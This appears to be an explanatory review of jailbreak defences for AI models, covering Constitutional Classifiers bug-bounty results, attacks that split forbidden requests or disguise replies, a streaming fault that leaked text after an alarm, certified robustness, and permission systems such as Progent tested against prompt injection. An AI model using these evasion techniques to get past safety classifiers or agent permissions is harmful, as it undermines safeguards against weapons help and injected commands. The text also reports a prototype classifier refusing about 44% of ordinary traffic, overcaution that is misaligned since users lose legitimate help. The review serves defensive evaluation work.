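Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes both allowed and forbidden requests and replies. The designers then translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

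In the original test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype. Anthropic described the system to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that could get answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

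The prototype's false alarms make the result less impressive. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, so no company could have used it in a product. The attackers may also have stopped early because they were paid once an answer reached half of the full detail.

In many of the best reports, attackers succeeded by exploiting the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned marks through volume. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to answer everything, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an operator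 should count it because a real attacker could use the fault.

A later version was much more practical. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and it refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than Claude alone. The tests included 5,681 attempts using methods the classifiers had not been trained on. Some of the attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but all were written in advance, so the 4.4% applies only to fixed attacks.

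Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that thousands of hours of attacks had failed to get all eight answers.

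Two of the rules helped the attackers. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon-maker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Those rules work well for finding weaknesses, but they make the result a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would take.

### The 2026 versions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, continued to attack the old design and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its reply so that a classifier reading only the reply did not recognise the subject. Both weaknesses came from checking the request and the reply separately.

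These attacks made the model's answers less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and a similar one cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much between the two, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The new design uses an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. To save money, later versions run an inexpensive check on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe on Claude's activations. Paid attackers tested each system on eight questions, and a vulnerability they found counted as high-risk if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of them.

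| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

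A defence's false-alarm rate matters as much as the attacks that a test finds. The final system refused about 0.05% of ordinary queries during a month of real traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few finds. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 finds on average. If finds occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none at that rate is about 12%. The same calculation for the two-classifier system gives nearly 50%, so the data cannot distinguish it from the final system. The protected model, the questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests.

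Attackers also learn as they go, so hours spent may be a more useful measure than a rate per query. The only high-risk find against the final system took 30 hours, and the only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100. Against the two-classifier system, high-risk finds took an average of 33 hours, and nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result depended on who was attacking, so a report needs to describe its attackers.

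Cunningham and colleagues also compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, using only those from attackers whose work was not in the training data. Leaving out all of an attacker's work is stricter than leaving out random prompts, as was leaving out whole datasets in Fomin's test. The best probe let through about 1.4% of these exchanges. However, the attackers had been targeting other systems, so this was not an adaptive test of the probe.

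Claims to have broken a defence need the same detail. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already public. If both sides had agreed on the questions and the grading rule beforehand, they would have had much less to argue about.

### Guarantees against every attacker in a class

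A defence that withstands every attack tried may still fail against a better one. A mathematical proof can rule this out, but only for a stated class of attacks. The best-known method of obtaining such a proof for images is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has probability $p > 0.5$ under that noise, no change to the image shorter than

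$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019. It holds because a short change moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so no classifier can give very different answers on the two.

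The proof does not depend on how the attacker searches, so the guarantee covers oblivious, transferred and adaptive attacks. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

But the guarantee covers only a narrow class of attacks. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed distance is 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each number by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. Many attacks on such photographs are allowed to change each number by up to 8 levels. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. The method also requires a limit on the size of the change. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so Rando and colleagues see little hope of applying such guarantees to language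 models.

Agents allow a different sort of guarantee, because a program outside the model can control what they do. The program checks each tool call against a set of permissions before it runs, and blocks any call they forbid. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare restaurants, and the permissions allow it to read reviews but not to make bookings. Even if a planted instruction completely fools the model, the program will block the booking. Narisetty and colleagues compare this approach to the fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by separating commands from data, not by filtering out malicious text.

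CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection in the class of attacks it covers succeeded.

Such a guarantee is limited by the permissions. It doesn't stop an attacker who can do harm with permitted actions, or one who wants the system to produce a misleading summary. Many systems also trust whatever the user types, so an attacker can defeat them if a user pastes in the attacker's text. The hardest cases are tasks that must depend on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one.

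### Progent under an adaptive attack

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reviewed seven of these permission systems. No one had put the whole group through an independent adaptive test like the one Nasr and colleagues ran on twelve other defences. Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own system and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The review acknowledges this elsewhere, so its warning that researchers had validated all seven systems only on fixed benchmarks is slightly too strong.

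Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and can widen during the task. The adaptive attack tried to get this model to permit a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that the user had already approved. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
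|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The evidence that it stops adaptive attacks is much weaker. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template without optimising it, and they suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not run the template on the undefended agent, which would have shown how much of the drop to 2.6% came from a weak attack. Du and colleagues' tailored prompt had the same problem, but they did run that check. The workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without Progent. Repeating the study three times shows that the result is stable for this template, but does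 not show that another template would fail.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle, so they have a commercial interest in the approach, though they describe their result as a single small data point.

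*AutoDojo* provides better evidence for Progent because it generated new injections against that defence. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. The new injections raised that rate for four of the five, but not for Progent. Narisetty and colleagues still see serious threats to Progent from attacks optimised with access to the model's gradients and from attacks that reach their goal using only the actions Progent allows.
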